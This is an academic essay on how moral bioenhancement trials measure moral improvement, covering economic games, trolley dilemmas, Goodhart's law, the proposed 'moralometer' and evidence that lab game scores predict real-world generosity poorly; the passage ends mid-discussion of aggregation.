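# Measuring moral improvement in enhancement trials, and what happens when the measures become targets

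## Enhancement trials, stand-in measures and Goodhart's law

Moral enhancement means deliberately making a person morally better. Parents, schools and religions have long attempted it through teaching and example. Moral bioenhancement attempts it with drugs, brain stimulation, genetic changes or other biomedical means. Philosophers have debated it in earnest since 2008, when Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published a case for it. They argued that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools and is poorly matched to technology that could destroy life on Earth. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) defends that argument against the philosopher John Harris and identifies what they see as the two central moral dispositions, altruism and a sense of justice.

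In the same year, Thomas Douglas made a narrower proposal in *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008). He looks for changes that would count as improvements on any plausible moral theory, and settles on weakening "counter-moral emotions", which are feelings that are bad motives in themselves or that interfere with good ones. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse towards violent aggression. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that gives good reason to expect her motives, taken together, to be better than they would otherwise have been. He does not claim that she will then act more morally. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, concede that people often direct sympathy at the suffering in front of them and neglect suffering far away, so acting well also takes sound judgement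 about what is best overall. Both points make enhancers hard to test, because a laboratory can record what a volunteer does in an afternoon but cannot directly observe her motives or judgement.

The substances usually proposed for moral enhancement already had other uses. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* (Budić, Galjak and Rakić, 2021) lists oxytocin (a hormone with a role in maternal care and trust), SSRI antidepressants, the beta-blocker propranolol, and stimulants such as methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit disorder. More recent proposals, such as those in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, include psychedelics, virtual reality and AI programs that question their users as Socrates did.

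### A typical trial

Much of the evidence on these substances comes from short laboratory experiments with healthy volunteers. Borissova, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) ran a fairly standard one in *Acute effects of MDMA on trust, cooperative behaviour and empathy*, although they were interested in psychotherapy, not enhancement. They recruited 25 people who had taken MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, at least once before. Each volunteer took 100 mg of MDMA on one visit and 100 mg of vitamin C on another, a week apart. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters were supposed to know which capsule was which, but the drug caused euphoria and jaw clenching, which the researchers concede helped to give it away.

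Volunteers began a set of tasks two hours after taking the capsule and had finished by the fourth hour. They rated how trustworthy 66 faces looked, said how six short stories made them feel, and made decisions about money. They came back three days after each dose to fill in mood questionnaires but did not repeat the tasks, so the trial measured social behaviour for about two hours per dose.

Other trials compare separate groups of people instead of the same people on two days. The largest recent example tested whether testosterone affects economic behaviour. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave 500 men testosterone gel in the nose and another 500 a placebo gel, waited 30 minutes, and then had them play many of the same games. The trial was not meant to improve anybody, but it matters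 here because it is so much bigger than most. The earlier testosterone experiments that reported statistically significant effects had between 24 and 118 participants each.

### The games and how they produce a score

Most of the tasks come from experimental economics. Players usually make decisions about real money, and the score is usually an amount, a fraction or a yes-or-no choice.

The dictator game is the simplest. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another person, who has no say. Researchers often treat the amount given as a proxy for altruism, since a purely selfish player would keep everything. Few groups of players do. In a study by Borissova and colleagues, volunteers with £5 to divide gave away an average of £2.77 after taking the placebo.

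In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. The proposer's score is the size of the offer, which reflects both generosity and fear of rejection. The responder's score reflects how much unfairness she will tolerate, and trials measure this differently. In their MDMA trial, Borissova and colleagues asked for the smallest offer a volunteer would accept (about £1.70 out of £5, with or without the drug), while Dreber and colleagues counted the fraction of unfair offers that each man rejected. Borissova and colleagues note that asking for a minimum can lead to less punishment of unfair offers than presenting real offers one at a time, so two trials that use the ultimatum game may not measure quite the same thing.

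The trust game also has two roles. An investor decides how much of a stake to send to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends all of a $10 stake, the trustee receives $30. If she returns half, both leave with $15, and if she keeps it all, the investor leaves with nothing. The amount sent is the usual score for trust, and the fraction returned is the score for trustworthiness. Here, too, the details vary. Dreber and colleagues used stakes of $10. In *Blocking D2/D3 dopamine receptors in male participants increases volatility of beliefs*, investor and trustee played 25 rounds, which gives the investor time to learn how the trustee behaves. Borissova and colleagues gave volunteers a notional £500 to divide among 20 entrepreneurs, showing them only a photograph of each one's face.

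A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player decides how much of her money to put into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who put in nothing. In the MDMA trial each volunteer had £5 and the experimenters doubled the pot. With 25 people sharing, a player gets back only 8 pence of each pound she puts in, so a selfish player contributes nothing, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. The volunteers contributed £4.81 of their £5 after the placebo and £4.73 after MDMA. Contributions after the placebo were so close to the maximum that they could hardly have risen, even if the drug had made people more public-spirited.

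The prisoner's dilemma reduces the same conflict to two people and one choice. Each decides whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With typical payoffs, each earns £3 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets £5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. The score is whether, or how often, a player cooperates, and it depends heavily on what she expects her partner to do. In *Chronic non-nutritive sweetener and free sugars consumption alters decision-making and risk-taking*, a diet study that included the game, people chose once without information, once supposing that the partner had cooperated, and once supposing that the partner had defected. They cooperated least when they supposed that the partner had defected. So a drug that merely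 made people more optimistic about strangers could raise the cooperation score.

The Social Value Orientation measure removes the partner's choices altogether. A participant works through a series of scales on which she picks one of several ways to divide points between herself and an unknown other person. The researcher averages what she kept and what she gave, subtracts 50 from each average, and converts the two results into an angle:

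angle = arctan((average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50))

Someone whose choices average 85 points for herself and 85 for the other person has an angle of 45 degrees. If the averages are 85 for herself and 50 for the other person, the angle is zero. It is negative if she gives up points to keep the other person's total down. Vizeli and Liechti (2018), in *Oxytocin receptor gene variations and socio-emotional effects of MDMA*, used the angle to compare MDMA with placebo across several pooled trials and found a rise too small to rule out chance.

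### The trolley dilemma

In moral dilemmas, people judge what should be done, usually with no money at stake. The most famous dilemma comes from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push version, you are standing on a footbridge next to a large man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Both versions trade one life for five, but most people approve of the switch and most reject the push. Psychologists call dilemmas like the push "personal", because the harm is direct and physical, and dilemmas like the switch "impersonal".

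Trials present a set of such stories and either count how many sacrifices a participant endorses or ask her how permissible each one is. The wording of the question matters. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* describes a trial of the sedative lorazepam that compared asking whether an act was permissible "for you" with asking whether it was permissible for somebody else.

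The greater difficulty is that people disagree about whether a higher or lower score is better. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, thinks that pushing the man is right and would count more endorsements of it as progress. Many other people would be alarmed by a drug that made its users readier to push. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, a trial with 180 participants, links a lower willingness to sacrifice one person with stronger guilt and shame. Refusing the sacrifice leaves five people to die, even if the stronger guilt and shame sound like an improvement. Researchers who use the dilemmas have to decide which answers are better before they can report moral improvement.

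### Scores, noise and effect sizes

The target is what one wants to improve, here how morally good a person is in life, including whether she tells the truth when lying would benefit her. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the target, such as the sum she gives away in a dictator game.

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are, either over repeated tests or across questions meant to capture the same thing. In a survey of 337 people in Serbia, Budić and colleagues combined five questions into a single score for utilitarian thinking and checked it with Cronbach's alpha, an index of how closely the answers to a set of questions are related. The index has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The utilitarian score reached 0.36, so the team dropped it, while a seven-question score for support of drug-based enhancement reached 0.91. Four of the five utilitarian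 questions came from a published scale that separates two attitudes, willingness to harm some people for the sake of others and impartial concern for everybody, and people who hold one need not hold the other.

Correlation describes how closely two measures rise and fall together across people, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In the MDMA trial, volunteers who rated themselves as more trusting did not behave in a reliably more trusting way in the tasks. External validity is how far a laboratory result predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. A dictator game would have some external validity if people who gave more in it also gave more to charity at home.

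Effect size puts different tasks on a common scale. Researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores between people, and often call the result Cohen's *d*. If gifts in a dictator game have an SD of $2, a drug that raises the average gift by $1 has an effect of 0.5 SD. In the trial by Dreber and colleagues, men on testosterone gave 3.7 cents less out of $10 than men on placebo. The paper's standard error implies an SD of about $2.10, so the effect was roughly 0.02 SD, or practically zero. This result is informative because the trial included 1,000 men, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 SD even at the team's strict significance threshold. It found no effect on any of its nine main outcomes. Effect size does not measure moral importance, though, and the 0.5 SD effect in the first example is still a difference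 of only $1.

### Goodhart's law

Even if giving in the dictator game correlated with kindness in daily life, researchers would have observed that correlation among untreated people, when nobody was trying to raise the score. The correlation might not hold once somebody does try. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." People now use the name Goodhart's law for the broader observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone selects on it or optimises it.

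The looser use covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant. Take a drug that raises giving in a dictator game:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, so if researchers choose this drug because it raised giving the most out of many, it will probably improve people less than its score suggests.
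- Causal Goodhart: the intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the target, as when the drug makes volunteers careless with money and they hand over more without caring any more about the person who receives it.
- Extremal Goodhart: the proxy moves into a range where its old relation to the target no longer holds, as when a high dose leads people to give away the rent to whoever asks.
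- Adversarial Goodhart: someone with other goals games the proxy, as when a manufacturer looks for the one version of the game in which its drug raises giving and tests the drug only on that.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between selection, which chooses among existing things by their score, and intervention, which changes the things themselves. An enhancement programme does both. Picking a drug from a list of candidates is selection, and they argue that some regressional loss is then unavoidable with any inexact measure. Giving the drug to a person is an intervention, which makes causal Goodhart effects possible too. The damage depends on how strongly people optimise for the score. One small trial using the dictator game creates hardly any of this pressure, but a whole field searching for the highest-scoring compound, or a regulator approving drugs because of their scores, would create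 a great deal.

Trials of this kind have so far produced mixed results, and some researchers doubt the measures as much as the drugs. *The Experimental Psychology of Moral Enhancement* (2018), a review by researchers who had found that propranolol changed moral judgements, raises the questions of how psychologists measure morality and whether their measures are reliable. Better drugs would not settle these questions. Suppose a pill did everything the trials look for, so that people who took it gave more in the dictator game, returned more of the money that others entrusted to them and cooperated more often with strangers. Even if the effects were large and held up in a trial of thousands, we could still ask whether those people were morally better.

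## What a measure of moral goodness would have to do

To answer that question, we would need a measure of how morally good a person is overall, and nobody has one. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, work out what it would take to build such a measure, which they call a moralometer. Sun is a psychologist whose research depends on measuring moral character, and Schwitzgebel is a philosopher who has often defended scepticism about self-knowledge. They describe their collaboration as partly adversarial, and Sun remains more optimistic. But they agree that scores on any feasible moralometer would probably have, at best, a small to medium correlation with how good people actually are.

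### When a test is valid

A test is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. According to Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, this requires that the attribute exists and that differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and a higher temperature makes the mercury expand. Correlation is not enough, since shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren only because both increase with age. Shoe size does not measure reading ability, because reading better does not cause larger feet.

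A dictator game measures altruism only if altruism exists as a trait and more altruistic people give more because of it. Other differences between people also affect how much they give. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which 47% of online workers gave financial need as their main motive for keeping a bonus instead of donating it.

Many psychologists think validity comes in degrees and depends on how a score will be used. Sun and Schwitzgebel adopt Borsboom's conditions but accept this point too. They note that crude ratings would be good enough for a magazine list that ranks Gandhi above Mussolini, but not for deciding whom to hire. Crude ratings wouldn't be enough for an enhancement trial either, because it has to detect small changes in ordinary people, often within a few hours.

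### Four requirements

There are two ways to build a moralometer. In a flexible measure, researchers ask somebody "How moral are you?", perhaps on a scale from 0 to 100, or ask her friends the same question about her, and leave it to the judge to decide what counts as moral. In a fixed measure, researchers choose the contents and the weights themselves and score everyone by the same rules, including people who reject those rules. The economic games are fixed measures. Sun and Schwitzgebel set four conceptual requirements for either kind:

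- There must be general facts about how morally good a person is.
- The measure must correctly identify which characteristics are good or bad.
- It must give those characteristics the right weights.
- It must apply clearly and consistently across people, groups and time.

If there are no moral facts, or if they vary without limit between cultures and situations, there is nothing general to measure. Sun and Schwitzgebel set these extreme views aside but take moderate versions seriously. Giving away an unexpected $100 is usually generous, but a parent may need the money for her child's dental work. A fixed measure would record only that she kept it. A friend who knew about the dental work could take it into account, which is the main advantage of flexible measures.

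However, a flexible measure is only as good as the judge's own morality. Adolf Eichmann, who helped to organise the Holocaust, appears to have thought highly of the moral character of his fellow Nazis. Researchers could instead rely on common opinion, and people do agree to some extent. Students at two American universities gave almost identical answers (a correlation of 0.98) about which personality traits matter to morality. But common opinion once accepted slavery. The remaining option is to adopt an ethical theory, but philosophers disagree about which one is right. A strict utilitarian measure would rank someone who is unpleasant to everybody around him but saves two lives a year through donations above a kind person who never gives to charity. Most people would not recognise that as a measure of morality, even if the theory were correct.

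Weighting virtues is difficult because there may be no fact about how much one virtue is worth in terms of another. *Further Methodological Troubles for the Moralometer* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) compares Tara, who is stingy but fair, with Nicholle, who is generous but plays favourites, and it is not clear who is better. Schwitzgebel still thinks some comparisons can be made, since Stalin was plainly worse than Martin Luther King, whatever King's vices and Stalin's virtues. Rough weights are good enough for a gap that large, but the gap between the drug and placebo groups in a trial will be much smaller.

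Consistency is a problem for both kinds of measure. A judge who cares only about compassion and fairness can rank two people in the opposite order from a judge who also cares about purity and respect for authority. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, separated the view of a person's character that the person and their acquaintances share from what only one side sees, and found that these parts mostly had different correlates. Fixed measures apply the same rules to everybody, but the same act can mean different things in different cultures. Some researchers have tested honesty by handing in "lost" wallets and counting how many people emailed the owner, but people in more collectivist cultures may think it honest to keep the wallet safe until the owner returns. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, add that researchers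 developed the main theories of moral judgement mostly on Western samples, which were often very small. One influential brain-imaging study of moral dilemmas, from 2001, had 18 participants, all undergraduates.

An enhancement trial makes consistency even harder to achieve, because the treatment may change the person doing the rating. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that someone who understands sexism well may notice traces of it in herself, while a more sexist person notices none. If a training course makes the second person more like the first, she may rate herself lower even though she has improved.

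Sun and Schwitzgebel consider purely flexible measures untenable. They think fixed measures are better but expect most theorists to reject any particular one.

### Traits that cause scores and totals that only add them up

Psychologists use the word construct for an attribute they cannot observe directly, such as depression or honesty. There are two standard models of how a construct relates to its indicators, the separate questions or tasks in a test.

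In a reflective model, the construct causes the indicators. If honesty is a single disposition, it makes a person tell the truth, return extra change and file accurate tax returns, and these behaviours should correlate because they have a common cause. For each indicator,

score = λ × trait + error

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the link between the trait and that indicator.

In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct. In the usual example, socioeconomic status, a pay rise increases a person's status, but an increase in status need not change her education. The indicators of a formative construct do not have to correlate with one another, and *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* points out that internal consistency therefore does not test their validity. If the five answers were meant to reflect one attitude, Budić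 and colleagues were right to drop their utilitarian score for its low Cronbach's alpha. A low alpha would not be a reason to drop a score that was only meant to add up five separate things.

Sun and Schwitzgebel leave open which model fits overall moral goodness. They say it could be formative, in which case compassion, fairness and loyalty would all be part of it even if they were unrelated.

If goodness is a single disposition, Borsboom's causal condition applies to the trial's whole score. If goodness is a total, it does not cause its parts, so the condition applies only to each part separately (honesty must cause the honesty score, for example), and the weights depend on what somebody decides to value. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, a paper about psychiatric diagnosis, calls such formative models a form of "measurement by fiat", because an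 analyst or another authority decides what the construct consists of.

### Three treatments with the same total

Suppose researchers define moral goodness as equal parts honesty, generosity and fairness. They measure honesty by whether volunteers report private dice rolls truthfully when a lie would pay better, generosity by gifts in a dictator game, and fairness by how evenly volunteers pay two people who did the same work. They convert each score into standard deviations and average the three. Generosity is the easiest score to raise, since the gift is a few pounds and anything that makes volunteers cheerful for an afternoon may increase it.

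The table shows three imaginary treatments. The last column gives the total for researchers who think that honesty should count double.

| Treatment | Honesty | Generosity | Fairness | Total, equal weights | Total, honesty double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| B | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| C | −0.3 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.075 |

With equal weights, all three treatments raise the total moral goodness score by the same amount. Treatment A makes people slightly better on every measure, B only makes them give more, and C makes them give more and lie more. These differences are not visible in the total alone.

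C would be hard to accept as an improvement equal to A even if B's extra giving reflected real generosity, and not mere carelessness with money, which would be causal Goodhart. Anyone who sincerely believes in the equal weights has to accept that they are equal, though, because the weights imply that enough generosity makes up for any amount of lying. Schwitzgebel describes averaging as the default approach to combining such measures, but doubts that it reflects morality. He suggests that a lie for an extra $1 in a task that seems to invite lying might be roughly neutral, while unfairness to a fellow participant in the same study might really hurt her.

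The problem gets worse when someone tries to maximise the total. Suppose a training course lasts ten hours, and each hour spent on generosity raises the generosity score by 0.06 SD, while each hour spent on honesty or fairness raises the score for that trait by 0.02 SD. Dividing the time equally among the three raises the total by 0.11. Spending all ten hours on generosity raises it by 0.20 and produces treatment B. Designers could arrive at this course without cheating, simply by choosing the schedule that raises the total most.

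Results from real composites can also depend on a single component. VanderWeele's *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) describes a study of 76,362 nurses that combined religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marriage into an index of social integration. Nurses in the top quarter of the index had a 21% lower rate of heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. When the researchers analyzed the components separately, they found evidence of an association only for religious attendance. The index was a predictor rather than an outcome, and the data were observational, but a reader who saw only the total might have advised people to make more friends to prevent heart disease, which the separate results did not support.

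VanderWeele does not object to averages as outcomes if the people using them value the items equally. He also describes a test of the reflective model that suits randomised trials. If a treatment works by changing a single underlying trait, each indicator should shift in proportion to its λ. With λ values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, a treatment that raised the trait by 0.5 SD should raise the three scores by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Treatment B changes only one score, so it fails this test.

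Enhancement researchers could run this test by reporting each component separately, but they would need much larger trials. A trial needs almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 SD at the usual significance threshold, so researchers could not tell A from B in a trial with 25 volunteers.

### Would measuring narrower traits help?

Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend that psychologists measure narrower traits, such as honesty or compassion, and argue that most of their objections to measuring general morality apply less strongly to these. Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim, while consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, generally think such a lie is permissible or even required. Both sides can still agree that the lie is dishonest. Honesty also has fewer components to weigh against each other than morality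 as a whole.

This seems right to me as a point about measurement in general, but it does less for enhancement trials than one might hope.

Trials rely heavily on short behavioural tasks, and measuring a narrower trait such as honesty, rather than overall morality, solves only part of the problem with these tasks. Sun and Schwitzgebel find it somewhat less dubious to infer general honesty from three measurements of honest behaviour than to infer overall morality from one act each of honesty, compassion and fairness. They still call such inferences highly problematic, perhaps especially when the behaviour comes from a laboratory task. On one account that they cite, honesty includes telling the truth, not stealing, following fair rules, keeping reasonable promises and not misleading people by leaving things out. A dice task covers only one or perhaps two of these. Small changes in setting can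 also have large effects on behaviour. Vives and Caspar describe a televised version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which 81% of participants gave what they believed was the final electric shock when the presenter was there, but only 25% did so when the presenter left the stage.

The other reason is that honesty is easier to measure partly because we no longer have to say whether more of it is good. Somebody running an enhancement trial still has to say whether more of a trait is good, and she needs two further premises: that more of the trait makes these people better, and that nothing else about them got worse. Treatment C would look excellent in a trial that measured only generosity. Douglas's definition of moral enhancement refers to a person's motives taken together, so a trial of one trait cannot show that anyone meets it. His strategy of choosing changes that would be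 improvements under any plausible moral theory helps with the first premise, but the second needs evidence about the other traits.

Narrowing works best when researchers want to know about one behaviour for its own sake. Schwitzgebel and two colleagues studied whether students eat less meat after a philosophy class on the ethics of eating it. The result is useful even if meat-eating reveals nothing about the students' general character. People can argue separately, without a moralometer, about whether eating less meat makes the students better people.

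Another reason for optimism is that trials compare groups and do not have to grade individuals. Sun and Schwitzgebel allow that noisy measures can support conclusions about groups, especially when the sources of error are similar on both sides of the comparison. They are more guarded in their poster summary, in Schwitzgebel (2025), *The Conceptual and Methodological Challenges of Developing a Moralometer*, where they write "maybe", given enough convergent evidence. Random assignment balances, on average, the sources of error that volunteers bring with them, such as financial need or a habit of flattering themselves, but not those that the treatment introduces. If a drug makes people careless with money, only the drug group becomes careless, and a larger trial would just measure the effect of the carelessness more precisely.

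## Economic games and behaviour outside the laboratory

Game scores can depend on more than concern for others and carelessness with money. Players also act on guesses about their partners, on their sense of what the situation calls for and on a wish not to look selfish, and some misunderstand the rules. How much this matters depends on how well the scores predict behaviour elsewhere. Since about 2000, economists have tested this by observing the same people in laboratory games and in "the field", meaning anywhere outside the laboratory, and have mostly found that the scores predict field behaviour poorly.

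### What goes into a game score

Behaviour in economic games depends partly on beliefs about the partner, as a comparison of the dictator and ultimatum games shows. The two differ mainly in whether the partner can retaliate by rejecting the offer. For *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had volunteers in London divide £10 in both games. In the dictator game, 37% gave nothing, but only 3% of proposers in the ultimatum game did, so fear of rejection must have motivated many of the offers. Scores in the trust game also depend on beliefs about the partner. In the London study, 47% of trustees sent nothing back, so an investor who kept her money may have been no less kind than the others, only better at guessing what her trustee would do. Optimism about strangers can therefore raise the trust score, as it can raise cooperation in the prisoner's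 dilemma. This complicates the research on oxytocin, which has often used the trust game.

Confusion is harder to spot because a confused player still gets a score. In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2020), 44 of 222 Belgian psychology students failed too many check questions, either through inattention or because they had not understood. Such players can bias the results as well as add random noise. In a public goods game, a selfish player who does not understand the rules and picks a number in the middle appears more cooperative than an equally selfish player who does understand them.

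The best-known evidence about norms and appearances comes from List (2007), *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, which changed the range of choices in the dictator game. In the baseline version, both players started with $5 and the dictator received another $5, which she could share in steps of 50 cents. Of 24 dictators, 71% gave something, and the average gift was $1.33. A second group of 46 dictators could also take $1 from the other player. Only 35% of them gave anything, and the average gift fell to $0.33. When List let a third group take up to $5, 10% gave, and the average dictator took $2.48.

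If people in the baseline game gave only out of concern for the other player, the extra option should have made no difference to them, because they could still give and had no reason to care about a meaner option they didn't want. The groups were fairly small, especially the baseline group, but List recruited them all from the undergraduates of one university, so it is unlikely that one group happened to be twice as generous as another.

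List suggests, in an explanation he calls speculative, that players infer which norm applies from the choices on offer. In the standard game, a person in authority gives the dictator some money and asks whether she would like to share it, and giving nothing is her most selfish option. When she can also take money from the other player, giving nothing becomes a moderate choice, and she can keep everything she was given without appearing greedy to the experimenter or to herself.

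Norms also held people back from taking. In List's final version, players earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity fund-raiser, and dictators could again take up to $5. Only 6% gave anything, but 66% neither gave nor took. List stresses that every version had some people who passed up the most selfish option. His experiment shows that the size of a gift in the standard game is a poor guide to how much altruism there is, not that altruism is an illusion.

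A drug could change how much people give in an economic game without changing how much they care about the other player. Suppose it made volunteers worry less about seeming selfish. Their gifts in the standard dictator game would probably fall, and some volunteers might take more in a version that allowed taking. Researchers who treated these results as a measure of altruism would wrongly conclude that the drug had reduced it.

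### Seven games and five staged situations

Most earlier studies had compared one game with one behaviour, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez wanted a more systematic test. Their 363 volunteers, mostly current and former University of London students, each came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics (LSE) on three days of the same week in summer 2012 and were paid £30 in total.

On the first day the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about past good deeds, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day they played seven games, once each and with different partners: two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a four-person public goods game. Each player started with £10 or divided £10, and the researchers paid everyone for one of the seven games, chosen at random. The games involved eight kinds of decision, although no volunteer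 made all eight.

The third day was the real test. Volunteers chose between consumer products, which had nothing to do with the study, and collected their £30 in notes and coins that let them give away almost any amount. They then left one at a time, about three minutes apart, and met a research assistant outside. Each volunteer faced one of five situations:

- The assistant asked for help carrying two large but light boxes to the basement. 88% helped.
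- He said that his phone battery was dead and asked to borrow a phone for a quick call. 70% lent him theirs.
- He was collecting for a children's charity. 58% gave something.
- He was collecting for an environmental charity. 33% gave something.
- He asked for money for the laboratory's own research. 50% gave something.

About two thirds of the correlations between different game decisions were statistically significant, mostly because people who were generous in one game were generous in others. But the decisions did not predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between the eight game decisions and six field measures (the five situations, plus the three donation situations combined). Only one was significant, a correlation of 0.54 between the amount sent in the trust game and giving to the children's charity. At the usual threshold,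 chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48 tests, and there is no obvious reason why sending money to an investment partner should predict this donation better than dictator gifts do. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, which describes the study with 40 correlations, none survived a correction for the number of tests.

The questionnaire did slightly better. Three of the eight decisions correlated with reported good deeds, but none of these correlations was above 0.2.

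I would not read these null results as proof that the true correlations are zero, because the samples were small. Between 44 and 73 people faced each situation, and some of the game decisions were made by only half of the volunteers. A sample of 50 has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.39 or higher. If the true correlation were 0.14, a sample of that size would find it significant only about one time in six. In the situation with the boxes, only six people refused to help, so no game could have told the volunteers apart very well. The study does make it unlikely that the games strongly predict everyday helpfulness, because strong correlations would have appeared repeatedly even in samples this small.

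### How little a correlation of 0.14 predicts

A meta-analysis deals with the problem of small samples by pooling the results of earlier studies. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) added one to the final version of their study, *On the external validity of social preference games*. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that 39.7% of the correlations between games and field behaviour in this meta-analysis were statistically significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14.

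The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one measure that a linear prediction from the other would account for. Here that is 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196, or about 2%. The other 98% of the variation in field behaviour comes from things the game does not capture, including chance. If both measures follow a bell curve, somebody who gives more than the median player in the game has about a 54% chance of also being above the median in the field, compared with 50% by chance.

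The estimate of 0.14 may be too high or too low. Studies that find a correlation are easier to publish than studies that don't, which would make the average too high, although the meta-analysis also included unpublished studies. Haesevoets and colleagues note that the average was 0.27 among papers that reported significant correlations, which is roughly what one would expect if papers whose samples happened to show large correlations drew the most attention. But the games and the field behaviours are both noisy, and noise makes correlations smaller.

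### Replies to the sceptics

The debate began in earnest in 2007, when List and Steven Levitt set out reasons why games might not generalise. These included that people in a laboratory know experimenters are watching them, play for unusual stakes and have a limited set of choices. In a critical reply published in 2011, the economist Colin Camerer argued that most experiments aim to test general theories of behaviour, not to forecast behaviour in a particular place, so a mismatch with some field setting need not count against them. He also argued that laboratory results generally hold up when researchers design the experiment to resemble the field setting.

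Camerer's first argument is a fair defence of experimental economics but does not help enhancement researchers much. An economist can learn from a dictator game that people are not purely selfish, even if the game cannot identify which people are kind at home. Someone who claims that a drug makes people morally better has to care about field settings, because the claim requires the drug to affect how people behave at home.

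Games did predict behaviour in some individual studies. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found in 2011 that fishermen who cooperated more in a public goods game exploited their shared fishing grounds less in their daily work. The result is impressive because the behaviour mattered to the fishermen's income and the game captured the same conflict between private gain and a common resource. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez sorted 26 earlier studies that had followed the same people from games into the field. By their classification, seven found a correlation, five found none and 14 had mixed results. They worry that the successes are over-represented, since a researcher who finds no link between an abstract game and some local behaviour can decide that the two were not comparable and leave the result unpublished.

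Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested something close to Camerer's second argument. In three experiments in Barcelona, they made the dictator game progressively more like a request for a charitable donation. The recipient became somebody in real need instead of another student, and players earned the money instead of being given it and handed it over face to face. A few days later, the same people left another session with €15 in cash and walked past an assistant who was collecting for charity. The correlation between giving in the game and giving to the collector rose sharply as the game became more like the donation.

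However, when the researchers emailed the participants some weeks later with a link to volunteering opportunities, the more realistic games were no better at predicting who would click on it. A game that resembles a donation predicts donations better, but the improvement apparently does not extend even to a similar kind of generosity. Researchers running an enhancement trial could build a game that predicts one behaviour well, but they would need another game for the next behaviour, and at some point it would be simpler to measure the behaviours themselves.

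### How much aggregation recovers

Haesevoets and colleagues reply, more technically, that one round of a game and one good deed are both unreliable measures of how somebody generally behaves. If researchers add up many rounds and many deeds, the random errors partly cancel out, and any real relationship between behaviour in the games and behaviour outside them should become easier to see.

Each student played eight one-off rounds of three games, with different payoffs each time. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and the commons dilemma. The commons dilemma reverses the public goods game. Four players decide how much to take from a shared pool, and whatever they leave grows and is divided equally among all four. The students also completed the Social Value Orientation measure and answered questions on 12 kinds of good behaviour, including giving blood, volunteering,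 recycling and political activism. After the check questions, 178 students remained.

The table gives the average correlations. The last column uses a single score that combines all 12 behaviours.

| Measure | One round, one behaviour | All rounds, one behaviour | All rounds, combined behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Public goods game | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
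| Commons dilemma | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Social Value Orientation (six choices) | – | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Aggregation clearly helps, except in the commons dilemma, where even the final correlation was not statistically significant. The standard formula for measurement error explains where the gains come from:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the behaviour measure)

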